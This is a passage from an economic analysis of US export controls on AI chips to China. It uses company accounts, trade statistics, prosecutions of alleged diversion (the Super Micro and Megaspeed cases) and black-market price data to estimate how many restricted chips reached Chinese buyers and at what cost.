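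Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May, and that in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on unsold H200s and related commitments in the first half of its financial year. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China between August and October, before it stopped shipping them.

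Nvidia's revenue allows a rough estimate of how many chips that was. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 processors, and the previous quarter's sales add at most another 30,000. The total is at most 13 per cent of the number authorised, though the estimate leaves out AMD. It fits the Reuters reporting in Republic World that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. It is harder to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that Reuters found waiting in Hong Kong. Even at $20,000 each, those would be worth $12 billion, several times the licensed Hopper sales to China that Nvidia recorded. Nvidia may still own most of them, or it may have sold them to intermediaries and recorded the revenue under another country. If it owns them and can't sell them elsewhere, a large charge should appear in its later accounts.

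Three limits determine how many chips a licensing system delivers:

deliveries = the smallest of demand, US licences and Chinese import permits

US licences did not limit the total number of chips delivered to China in 2026, since they covered 879,000 chips and perhaps 110,000 were delivered. If the Commerce Department had approved all 3.4 million chips requested, few more would have reached China. Weak demand is unlikely to explain the low deliveries, given how many chips companies requested. Those requests may be inflated, however, because several suppliers can apply to serve the same buyer, and a buyer that expects partial approval has reason to ask for too much. Beijing's limits are a more likely cause of the low deliveries.

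This applies only to the H200 and similar chips. The US government still refused licences for Nvidia's newer and much faster processors, and a company without a licence could not buy even an H200. The licence terms also mattered, but mainly to Nvidia, which reports that it could not pass any of the 25 per cent tariff on to its Chinese customers.

### Guidance without China and the results of November 2026

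Nvidia left Chinese data-centre processors out of its forecasts throughout 2026. In February it forecast revenue of $78 billion for the quarter to April, and revenue came to $81.6 billion without any Hopper shipments to China. In August it forecast $108 billion for the quarter to October. Revenue came to $115.8 billion, and the $2.4 billion from China accounted for almost a third of the amount above the forecast. Such forecasts show how little a company is counting on a market, but they are also prudent, because the company can beat them if the sales happen and doesn't have to correct them if a government blocks the sales.

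Kress announced the end of the licensed shipments on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS published its remote-access rule, and gave no reason, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). Beijing's restrictions, the new US rule and the spying scandal are all possible explanations. At the same time she forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3 per cent. That margin is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia had just earned from all its licensed Hopper sales to China, so an outsider could not detect the loss of that business from total revenue.

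NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Kress also expected revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in the following financial year, because demand far exceeded supply. That implies annual revenue of around $740 billion. The loss Jefferies expected from the new rule would be 6 to 8 per cent of that. Kress knew about the rule when making the forecast, so the forecast is good evidence that Nvidia expected to sell the chips to other customers.

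Nvidia's purchase commitments are a weaker sign of confidence. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But Nvidia made these commitments before the rule, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. The commitments also make Nvidia more vulnerable to a rule that removes more demand than other customers can replace. The H20 charge arose this way, on a much smaller scale.

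### Toolmakers

Applied Materials estimated in October 2022 that the first broad chip rule would cost it about $400 million in sales a quarter, or $1.6 billion a year. Yet in 2024 Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan). This was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and nearly 39 per cent of the five companies' total sales, according to a report by the House Select Committee on China described in BusinessLive's *China bought nearly $40bn in chip gear despite Western curbs* (2025). The figures imply that Chinese purchases were about $23 billion in 2022.

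Applied Materials' warning may still have been right, because it concerned only the tools that the rule covered, while the $38 billion includes every tool that Chinese factories could still buy. Suppose a toolmaker sells China $1 billion of advanced machines and $1 billion of older ones each year, and a rule then stops all the advanced sales. Chinese factories increase their purchases of older machines to $2.5 billion, using $2 billion of them to make more ordinary chips and keeping the rest in reserve in case the rules tighten. The toolmaker's sales to China rise by 25 per cent even though the rule blocked all the sales it targeted.

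Sales of older, permitted tools probably explain much of the real increase. The committee found that the sales were legal and complained that they had made China more competitive in a wide range of semiconductors, not only the most advanced.

Stockpiling probably contributed as well. It should produce a surge followed by a slump, and Mark Dougherty, the president of Tokyo Electron's US business, said in 2025 that the industry's Chinese sales had begun to decline. But he attributed the decline partly to new regulations, and the December 2024 package would have reduced sales even without stockpiling. Counting the machines that Chinese factories had bought but not installed would help separate the effects of stockpiling from those of the regulations. The distinction matters to the buyer because a machine bought before a ban can keep making chips for years, although it will need spare parts and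 servicing.

Other evidence suggests that the rules were weak. In 2024 the committee's leaders alleged that three of the toolmakers' major Chinese customers, SwaySure, Shenzhen Pengxinxu and SiEn, had ties to a secret network supporting Huawei, and BIS barred exports to them that December. If the allegation is true, lawful sales had been helping a company that BIS blacklisted in 2019. The committee also found that Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not. It therefore recommended that the allies restrict sales to all of China instead of listing individual chipmakers, and that they control the components China needs to build its own tools.

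The five companies' combined sales do not show how much each of these causes contributed to the increase, or how much of it went to American rather than foreign suppliers. If ASML and Tokyo Electron gained most of it, the US rules mainly moved orders from American companies to their rivals. If the American companies gained equally, older tools and stockpiling are the better explanation. Either way, the sales make it unlikely that the controls prevented China from expanding its production of ordinary chips. The sales are poor evidence about the most advanced chips, because a factory can buy a lot of equipment and still lack a machine it needs to make them.

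## Trade data and investigations on chips sent through third countries

Nvidia's accounts classify revenue by direct customer, so customs records are sometimes a better way to find out whether a server sold to a Malaysian firm ended up in Shanghai. Suppose Taiwan ships China $100 million of AI servers a month until a rule forbids it, and Chinese buyers then get the same servers through Malaysia. Taiwan's monthly server exports to China should fall by $100 million, and those to Malaysia should rise by about as much. Malaysia's server exports to China should also rise. If the Malaysian exporter hides the shipments, China may instead record imports that Malaysia did not record as exports.

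Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Plausibly, only the exporter would hide the trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so the importer has less reason to deceive customs.

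The records can also differ for innocent reasons. China attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country records where it sends them. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and a Singapore distributor sells it on to China, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, which add only a few per cent.

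Comparing the two countries' records can also miss diversion. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, that the shippers had declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If the importer gives the same description on arrival, the servers appear in neither country's server figures.

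### Malaysia's import boom

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025. It had imported $4.9 billion in all of 2024, so the monthly average roughly quadrupled. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) takes these figures from Taiwanese government data that a user posted on X.

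Some of these processors had legitimate uses in Malaysia. Technology companies were building data centres there, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn and the American company Super Micro had opened server plants in the state of Johor. Super Micro's plant could ship up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to another report from TrendForce (2025). Server plants import processors and export them inside computers, so Malaysia's processor imports can soar even if the country exports none separately. Buyers also had reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences from May 2025. Tom's Hardware links some of the purchases to that deadline.

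Customs codes make it harder to separate these explanations. One six-digit international code covers all processors and controllers, from an Nvidia H100 to the chip that runs a washing machine, and the codes for computers combine AI servers with much cheaper machines. Where customs offices also publish quantities, the average value per unit can help. The servers seized in Malaysia were worth about $400,000 each, so even a few hundred would noticeably raise the average for a category of ordinary computers.

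Export totals can be uncertain. Tom's Hardware puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $1.87 billion, while TrendForce gives $2.40 billion, and both cite the same Taiwanese trade agency. The difference may come from a revision or the choice of product codes. Even by Tom's Hardware's lower figure, these exports were 4.7 times as large as a year earlier, so the increase is not in doubt.

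Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4 per cent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian server figures. Such records can show that a particular route exists, but they depend on the exporter describing the product accurately, so their total is a poor measure of the size of the trade.

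A shift in trade can easily look like rerouting, as it does with chipmaking tools. In 2025 China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking tools from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, but only about $2 billion directly from the United States, according to KrASIA. American toolmakers have large factories in Singapore and Malaysia, so many of the machines shipped from there are probably American products that never passed through the United States. Selling them to China is lawful if the sale complies with the licence rules. Counting only direct exports from the United States would greatly overstate how much American equipment China had lost.

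### The Joint Research Centre study

Researchers need a comparison group to separate the effect of the rules from other changes in trade. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between January 2017 and August 2024. It covers 32 product codes: 17 for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and related components, and 2 for wafers and their chemicals. US measures of June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023 affected up to 11 of the chip codes and 5 of the equipment codes. The study leaves out Entity List additions because they restrict only sales to named companies.

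(Their description of the November 2023 measure includes memory controls and about 140 listings that BIS in fact announced in December 2024. The mistake does not affect the estimates, because the data end before then.)

US exports of a restricted chip to China might fall because demand for that chip is falling everywhere, or because China is buying less of everything. The study allows for both by comparing four changes:

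effect = (restricted goods to China − restricted goods to other countries) − (unrestricted goods to China − unrestricted goods to other countries)

Suppose exports of restricted chips to China fall by 30 per cent and those to other countries fall by 5 per cent. Exports of unrestricted chips to China fall by 8 per cent and those to other countries rise by 2 per cent. The estimated effect is (−30 + 5) − (−8 − 2) = −15 percentage points. Bonnet and colleagues make this comparison with a Poisson regression, which can include months without exports. A coefficient b corresponds to a proportional change of e^b − 1.

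The table shows the estimated effect on exports of restricted goods to China, which here includes Hong Kong and Macau.

| Exporter | Chips | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −22%, significant only at the 10% level | +19%, not significant |
| The six others combined | 0%, not significant | +66% |
| European Union | −8%, not significant | +139% |
| Japan | −16%, significant only at the 10% level | +65% |
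| Singapore | +37% | +94% |
| South Korea | +17%, not significant | +24%, not significant |
| Malaysia | +1%, not significant | +11%, not significant |
| Taiwan | −26% | −38% |

The estimate for US chips is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 39 per cent to no change. A second regression, which uses only months with positive exports, gives a fall of 36 per cent. Either estimate could be consistent with a complete stop in exports of restricted chips, because the codes also contain many unrestricted chips. If advanced processors made up 22 per cent of exports in a code and the rule blocked all of them, exports in that code would fall by only 22 per cent.

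Bonnet and colleagues also convert their estimates into an equivalent export tax, which needs careful interpretation for the same reason. They divide the percentage fall by an assumed elasticity of 5, meaning that a 1 per cent tax would reduce exports by 5 per cent, and get a tax of about 4 per cent for US chips. This fairly describes the average trade in these codes, but a Chinese laboratory cannot lawfully get an H100 by paying 4 per cent more.

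Rerouting would also bias the estimate, because the rerouted goods are counted in the comparison group. Suppose a US company ships $100 million of chips to China and $100 million to Malaysia, and then redirects $20 million of the Chinese shipments to Malaysia. Exports to China fall by 20 per cent, but they fall by a third relative to exports to Malaysia. If the redirected chips are then sent on to China, the buyer has lost nothing. In practice the comparison group includes more than a hundred destinations, so the bias is probably much smaller.

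Bonnet and colleagues looked for rerouting by testing whether exports to the ten ASEAN countries rose after the US measures. Neither chip nor equipment exports from the US changed significantly. Chip exports from the other six economies rose by 5 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from −7 to +19 per cent. Their equipment exports to the region rose by 21 per cent, or by 36 per cent when the regression also includes exports to China. The additional equipment could have been on its way to China or intended for new factories in Southeast Asia, but Bonnet and colleagues did not examine the onward trade.

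Singapore is the only one of the six whose chip exports to China clearly rose. The study attributes this to Singapore's assembly plants and its role as a regional trading hub, so the increase could be substitution, rerouting or both.

These results provide little evidence about AI servers. The 32 codes cover processors but not computers, so the data exclude processors shipped inside servers. The data also end in August 2024 (March 2024 for Singapore), before the largest known cases of alleged diversion. The fall in Taiwan's chip exports to China is better evidence about AI processors, because Nvidia's leading chips come from Taiwan. It suggests that the US rules, or Taiwan's own caution, restricted direct shipments to China.

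For equipment, the study supports the evidence from company accounts that foreign suppliers gained. The other economies' extra sales to China were about $11.5 billion a year. Some of the increase reflects China's own investment plans, and a stricter specification that accounts for these more fully lowers the estimated increase from 66 to 37 per cent. The increase was also larger after the November 2023 measure, when Chinese factories had more reason to fear Dutch and Japanese controls and buy ahead of them, than after the October 2022 one. Substitution and stockpiling are lawful, but they weaken a restriction's effect on the buyer just as diversion does.

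### The Super Micro case

Criminal cases can establish where particular servers went, which trade statistics rarely do. On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they conspired to send servers with restricted processors to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The defendants are presumed innocent.

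The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They also allege that most of the servers bought at the defendants' direction went to China, so the total sent there could be well over $1 billion, but the release does not include a figure.

Even the lower sum is large for a period of about three weeks. The Malaysian seizure of October 2026 would amount to about 2 per cent of it. The government had just stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence, so Chinese companies may have turned to smuggled servers to replace it. But Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell processors were also becoming widely available that spring, which would have encouraged smuggling even without the H20 licence requirement.

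Super Micro's shares fell about 12 per cent in after-hours trading on the day of the arrests (Fortune, 2026). They also fell sharply in regular trading on Friday (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge the company and described its compliance team as a target of the deception.

The fall in Super Micro's share price is weak evidence about how much the company earned from Chinese buyers. Investors also had to consider penalties, which can reach twice the value of the goods, or $5 billion if the authorities held the company responsible for all the servers. They may also have feared that Nvidia would favour other server makers or that honest customers would leave. Any of these concerns could have lowered the share price even if the company had immediately replaced every sale to the Southeast Asian buyer.

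Nvidia's share price would be an even worse guide. The company's revenue in the two financial years to January 2026 was $346 billion, so $2.5 billion of servers, which also contain other companies' parts, accounts for at most 0.7 per cent of that. Ending this trade would not visibly lower the share price, although the servers mattered a good deal to the buyers.

### The Megaspeed figures

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has bought Nvidia hardware worth billions of dollars. Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS added the company to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that it and six other companies were or would become involved in diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. The Justice Department is criminally investigating the company but has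 not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

Press reports give very different figures for Megaspeed's business, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported from 2023 to November 2025, at a minimum |
| $13.3 billion | 110 internal contract approvals in 2024 and 2025 |
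| $4.2 billion | Advance payments by an Alibaba subsidiary to Megaspeed and other companies |
| $7.5 billion | Chips allegedly diverted by a wider network linked to Megaspeed, at a minimum |

The $4.6 billion comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records and is the best measure of what Megaspeed received. The $13.3 billion comes from internal documents that Reuters examined. That figure includes customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026) reports that Reuters could not establish how many of the deals Megaspeed carried out.

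Two entries show how the larger total could count the same machines more than once. In one, Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary, was to pay a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. The other is Megaspeed's $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million a system. If the 440 systems were among the 615, adding the entries would count them twice.

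The $7.5 billion figure comes from an investigation by The Information, which alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore had moved around 240,000 Nvidia processors into China. Reuters could not verify the allegation, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That figure exceeds Megaspeed's recorded imports, so if both figures are right, the network must have had other suppliers.

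Bloomberg's reporting also allows a rough estimate of how many chips are missing. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is 37 per cent of the total, or about $1.7 billion at the average price. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China. Inspections can also overcount. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants fooled inspectors with non-working replicas.

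Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed on 30 November 2026 that a rack with 72 restricted processors found in a Shanghai data centre was one it had shipped lawfully to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Financing documents connected the rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, and Gigabyte has not named its customer, so the discovery does not establish that Megaspeed diverted anything.

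The listing probably changed little for Nvidia, which had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Four days before the listing, BIS had also begun to require licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore and Malaysia. The listing added a presumption that BIS would refuse those licences. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, argued that BIS had left out a provision needed to cover chips made abroad. BIS rejects this, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* agrees that a separate worldwide rule already covers those chips. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on the day of the listing, so its share price cannot be used to isolate investors' reaction to the listing.

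### Estimates of the number of diverted chips

To calculate a national total, researchers have to estimate undetected diversion. They often express the result in H100-equivalents, because a newer processor can do the work of several older ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of an Nvidia H100.

| Source | Period | Method | Central estimate | 90% range |
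|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Number of sellers times chips per seller | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | CNAS estimate for 2024, projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Known cases, scaled up, combined with sales by Chinese resellers | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimates that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training AI models in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. It describes this result as a distribution of possible outcomes rather than a count of confirmed cases.

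Epoch AI uses two methods and averages the results. It first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 per cent of that total. Epoch AI then reduces the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and increases it for cases that nobody has detected:

estimated diversion = chips in known cases × share that really reached China / share of diversion detected

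If about 150,000 of the 282,000 actually arrived, and the authorities and journalists have detected 80 per cent of all diversion, the true total is about 190,000. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, Epoch AI's central assumption, the total is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. These rough figures are close to Epoch AI's own results for this method, a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The width of the range therefore comes mostly from the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect.

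The other method starts from the Chinese market. Reporters had found dozens of sellers of restricted chips, and Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers would have sold 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 altogether. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to 144,000. Its full simulation gives a higher figure because a few very large sellers can dominate the market. The method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period to the end of 2025.

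Two of the three estimates rely on the third, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about the number and size of sellers. If CNAS misjudged the market, all three are wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's count of known cases provides some independent support, although most of that count comes from two cases that no court has decided. Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from 2025, for which Epoch AI assumes more smuggled chips and a larger share of Blackwells.

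In November 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis claimed that chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts were in China in breach of US law, which implies a larger total than Epoch AI's central estimate. If an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment need about 1.4 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for more than a million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells, which do more computation per watt. Chips that arrived in 2026 may account for part of the difference between the two estimates.

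Epoch AI's central estimate is that diverted chips account for about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Diversion on this scale would have greatly weakened the restrictions for Chinese buyers while adding little to the sellers' total revenue.

### Rented computing abroad

None of these estimates includes remote access, which creates no mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade records. Many rentals abroad were lawful until the rule of November 2026, so counting them as smuggling would overstate violations. Ignoring them, however, would make the shortage look worse than it was.

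The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting a quarter of their AI computing power abroad by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia). Rented capacity would therefore have to grow faster than capacity inside China during 2027, rising from a third of it to half. The forecast for the end of 2026 is more plausible, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to obtain a licence. The forecast for 2027 depends on how strictly BIS enforces the rule.

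The world has enough rentable chips to make these figures possible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 9 million were available for rent. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that China held about 1.9 million. For rented chips to make up a quarter of China's total compute, it would need to rent about 620,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of those available. The 9 million is an upper limit on the supply open to China, since other customers were renting most of it.

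Megaspeed's contracts suggest how such rentals work. Apex's refundable deposit per system was about the same as the price per system in Megaspeed's order, so the customer may have financed nearly the whole purchase. A restriction on exports to China adds some expense and inconvenience for such a buyer but reduces its computing power only slightly. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and disputes its own subsidiary's place on the Entity List.

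Evidence about a finished AI model usually doesn't show whether its developer used rented or smuggled chips. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell processors. If DePue is right, the restriction failed to keep these companies from using the chips, but they could have rented them in Malaysia or used smuggled ones in Shanghai.

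### The estimates in the share-price model

The share-price model described earlier can be used to compare what these estimates mean for buyers and sellers. In that model, the buyer's loss of supply is q(1 − d), where q is the share of direct sales that the rule stops and d is the share of those sales that return through third countries. The diversion estimates are numbers of chips, so calculating d also requires an estimate of how many direct sales the rules stopped.

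Suppose that, without the rules, Chinese companies would have bought 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. That is a fifth, close to China's share of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2024. Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories. If 800,000 of these were imports, the rules stopped 3.2 million of the 4 million, so q is 0.8, as for the strict rule in the earlier example. The table uses that rule's other values too: investors had given the rule a 50 per cent chance, the restricted sales made up 10 per cent of the seller's value, and the seller resold 30 per cent of the chips that did not return to China.

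| Chips diverted by the end of 2025 | d | Buyers' loss of American chips | Seller's abnormal return | Buyers' loss with remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 0.09 | 73% | −2.5% | 60% |
| 660,000 | 0.21 | 64% | −2.2% | 48% |
| 1.6 million | 0.50 | 40% | −1.4% | 17% |

Using the high diversion estimate instead of the low one reduces the buyers' loss from 73 to 40 per cent. The last column adds rented chips to d, assuming they already made up a quarter of China's total at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress gives that share for the end of 2026, so the column probably understates the loss. It still shows that remote access could matter as much as smuggling.

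The result also depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the rules. The loss without remote access ranges from 64 down to 20 per cent if that number was 3 million instead of 4 million, and from 82 down to 60 per cent if it was 6 million. A figure as high as 6 million is doubtful, given Nvidia's limited supply.

The seller's share price is little help in choosing between the diversion estimates. The abnormal returns in the table differ by only 1.1 percentage points, about half as much as the hypothetical chip company's shares move on an ordinary day for reasons unrelated to the market. Even a perfectly measured fall would reflect only the diversion that investors expected at the time. If they expected 290,000 chips to get through and 1.6 million did, the shares would fall by 2.5 per cent. A researcher who knew every other number in the model would then infer that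 Chinese buyers had lost 73 per cent, when they had lost only 40 per cent.

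## What restricted chips cost in China

Estimates of smuggled and rented chips leave Chinese buyers' losses very uncertain. The price gap between China and other countries measures those losses more directly, because buyers pay more for a chip that is scarce, but it is almost no use for measuring the effect on the seller. When a Shenzhen company pays $450,000 for a server that costs $300,000 in Singapore, Nvidia earns no more than on any other server, and the extra $150,000 goes to carriers, tax offices and intermediaries.

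### What makes up a gap

The table splits that 50 per cent gap into its parts, with invented figures.

| Component | Amount | Share of the price abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Price abroad | $300,000 | |
| Transport and tax | $30,000 | 10% |
| Servers lost to seizure, one in 11 | $33,000 | 11% |
| Intermediary's margin | $27,000 | 9% |
| Scarcity | $60,000 | 20% |
| **Price in China** | **$450,000** | **50% more** |

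Transport and tax would cost the buyer $30,000 even without a restriction. The intermediary pays for 11 servers for every 10 it delivers, which adds $33,000 to the $330,000 cost of each server delivered. It also requires $27,000 to compensate for its work and the risk of prison. If intermediaries could get as many servers as they liked on these terms, competition would hold the price at $390,000, so the remaining $60,000 can persist only if their supply is limited.

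An outsider can see the $450,000 price but not how much of it is due to scarcity. If customs officers seized one server in five instead of one in 11, scarcity would account for only about $10,000 of that price, but the restriction would still cost the buyer $120,000.

Turning a price into a number of missing chips takes one more assumption, the elasticity e of purchases to price:

purchases with the rule / purchases without it = (450,000 / 330,000)^(−e)

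With an elasticity of 1, Chinese companies buy 27 per cent fewer servers. The reduction is 14 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and 46 per cent if it is 2.

### Why a small gap is ambiguous

A large gap between chip prices in China and elsewhere means that something is limiting shipments. Otherwise, even if Chinese demand surged, traders would ship more chips until the prices nearly met. A small gap can mean either that chips arrive easily through third countries or that Chinese demand is weak.

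Demand for smuggled chips can be low because buyers have substitutes. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of its price. A buyer who could run the same software on either would not pay much more per unit of performance for an H100. Permitted Nvidia chips and remote access also reduce demand for smuggled chips. In July 2025 black-market trade slowed once Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

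Black-market demand can also be low because large companies avoid smuggled chips. TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024), which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that large cloud companies were reluctant to use such chips, while small ones worried less. The black-market price then reflects only what small companies will pay, so it could be close to the foreign price even while a large company such as Alibaba goes without the chips.

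The number of chips sold would help to separate these cases. If the price gap narrows while sales rise, chips have become easier to get, but if it narrows while sales fall, demand has fallen.

### Resale prices since 2023

The table compares reported prices in China with prices elsewhere at about the same time. The servers hold eight chips each.

| Date | Product | Price in China | Price elsewhere | Gap |
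|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 chip | $20,000 | About $10,000 | 100% |
| September 2024 | H100 chip | $23,000 to $30,000 | $20,000 to $23,000 | 0 to 50% |
| July 2025 | B200 server | 3m to 3.5m yuan | About $300,000 | About 50% |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | About 4m yuan | About $500,000 | About 14% |
| April 2026 | B300 server | About 7m yuan | About $550,000 | About 80% |
| June 2026 | B300 server | More than 8m yuan | $400,000 to $550,000 | 100 to 175% |
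| October 2026 | B300 server | 18.5m yuan | About $600,000 | About 360% |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $3m to $3.4m | $500,000 to $600,000 | 400 to 580% |

The 2023 price comes from two vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market who spoke to Reuters (Inquirer Business, *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, 2023). Another vendor charged $17,709 that year (Pan and Deng, *Tech war*). These prices were for a handful of chips. Training a large language model from scratch took more than 30,000 A100s by one estimate, and nobody in Huaqiangbei could supply that many. The A100 was therefore much scarcer for a large laboratory than the doubled price suggests.

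The H100 became cheaper in China as supply improved. After BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, a server with eight H100s cost as much as 3.2 million yuan there, but by September 2024 the price had fallen to about 2.5 million, according to TrendForce. Single chips in Shenzhen cost only slightly more than abroad at that time (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*), though online sellers asked up to $33,000.

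The price gap of about 14 per cent in late 2025 is the smallest for a Blackwell server. Easy smuggling is a likelier explanation than weak demand, because the B300 had just come out and was among the best chips available. Epoch AI also estimates that much of the diversion happened in 2025. An ordinary import tax could account for most of a gap this small.

Prices then rose quickly. Four industry sources blamed scarcity that followed the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March 2026, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own smuggling investigations. Chinese companies also needed far more computing power. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the AI text processed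 worldwide had risen from 5 to 32 per cent in a year.

Older chips also became more expensive. The price of a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, tripled between late 2025 and June 2026 to as much as 600,000 yuan. Competition for such an old chip suggests that buyers were short of computing power in general, not just the newest model.

These gaps also reflect Beijing's block on the H200. The Standard's sources said uncertainty over that chip had pushed up the price of the B300. If Chinese customs had let the H200s in, some buyers would have bought H200s instead, and the B300's gap would have been smaller under the same US rule.

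A company with $60 million can buy 100 B300 servers at $600,000 each but only 20 at $3 million, so the restriction binds it tightly. However, this price gap applies only to smuggled chips bought at the higher price. Multiplying it by all the computing power in China would greatly overstate the cost, since most of that capacity consists of Chinese chips, legal imports and servers bought when smuggling was cheap.

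### Rental prices

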